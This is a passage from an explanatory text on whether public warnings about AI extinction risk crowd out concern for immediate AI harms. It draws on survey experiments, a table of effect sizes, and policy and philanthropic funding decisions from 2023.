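By Ord's estimates, removing a small amount of risk from AI is likewise worth only 11% more than removing the same amount from nuclear war. We can learn little from the experiments about how people handle risks as small as 0.1%, because the researchers drew the chances of survival at random from between 1% and 99%. People might well ignore ten such risks altogether, but the researchers didn't test this.

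### Whether talk of extinction distracts from lesser harms

Some critics think attention to extinction does harm by drawing concern away from other problems. The dispute has been especially sharp over AI. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public assesses risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and some in Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing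 various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

The headlines about existential risk made people consider AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on views of immediate harms was inconsistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
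| Capability (five-point scale) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood (ten-point scale) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact (ten-point scale) | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the significance levels for the large number of hypotheses they tested. Only the fall in perceived impact supports the critics, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. In every group, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones.

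The experiments are good evidence that a brief reminder of extinction does not make people stop worrying about bias or job losses, but they do not justify the statement in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants rated each danger separately, so they could be very worried about all of them, while a government or newspaper has to choose among them. Coleman and colleagues found that extinction looked much more important when judged alone than in a ranking, so separate ratings may hide the competition the critics have in mind. Reading five headlines is also very different from seeing months of news coverage.

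Stated concern may also lead to very little action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public campaigning on AI, and that people become more concerned when they hear about harms closer to home, such as job loss or damage to their mental health. The researchers work for advocacy groups with a practical interest in what persuades people. A message that raises concern in a survey may still not lead anyone to attend a meeting or vote differently.

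### Evidence from policy and funding

Decisions by governments and donors are a more direct test of crowding out. In spring 2023, after the release of the AI model GPT-4, public warnings about extinction from AI became prominent. President Biden's executive order on AI that October still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. But at an international summit on AI safety that Britain held the following month, three of the four discussions of risk were about catastrophic dangers and only one was about threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said existing national and international processes were better suited to those issues.

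Funding for work on immediate harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Its previous grant to the group, in 2021, was $0.57 million over five years. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

These decisions are hard to interpret because nobody knows what governments and donors would have done without the warnings. Interest in every aspect of AI was growing quickly, so spending on immediate harms could have increased even if talk of extinction had held it back. Foundations may also have planned their grants before the warnings began.

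All of this evidence concerns competition between different harms from AI, and attention to one danger of a technology may well draw attention to its others. The same reasoning doesn't apply to pandemics, wars and failing institutions. A foundation with a fixed budget that gives another $10 million to AI safety has to give $10 million less to other causes, even if its staff remain just as worried about the next pandemic.
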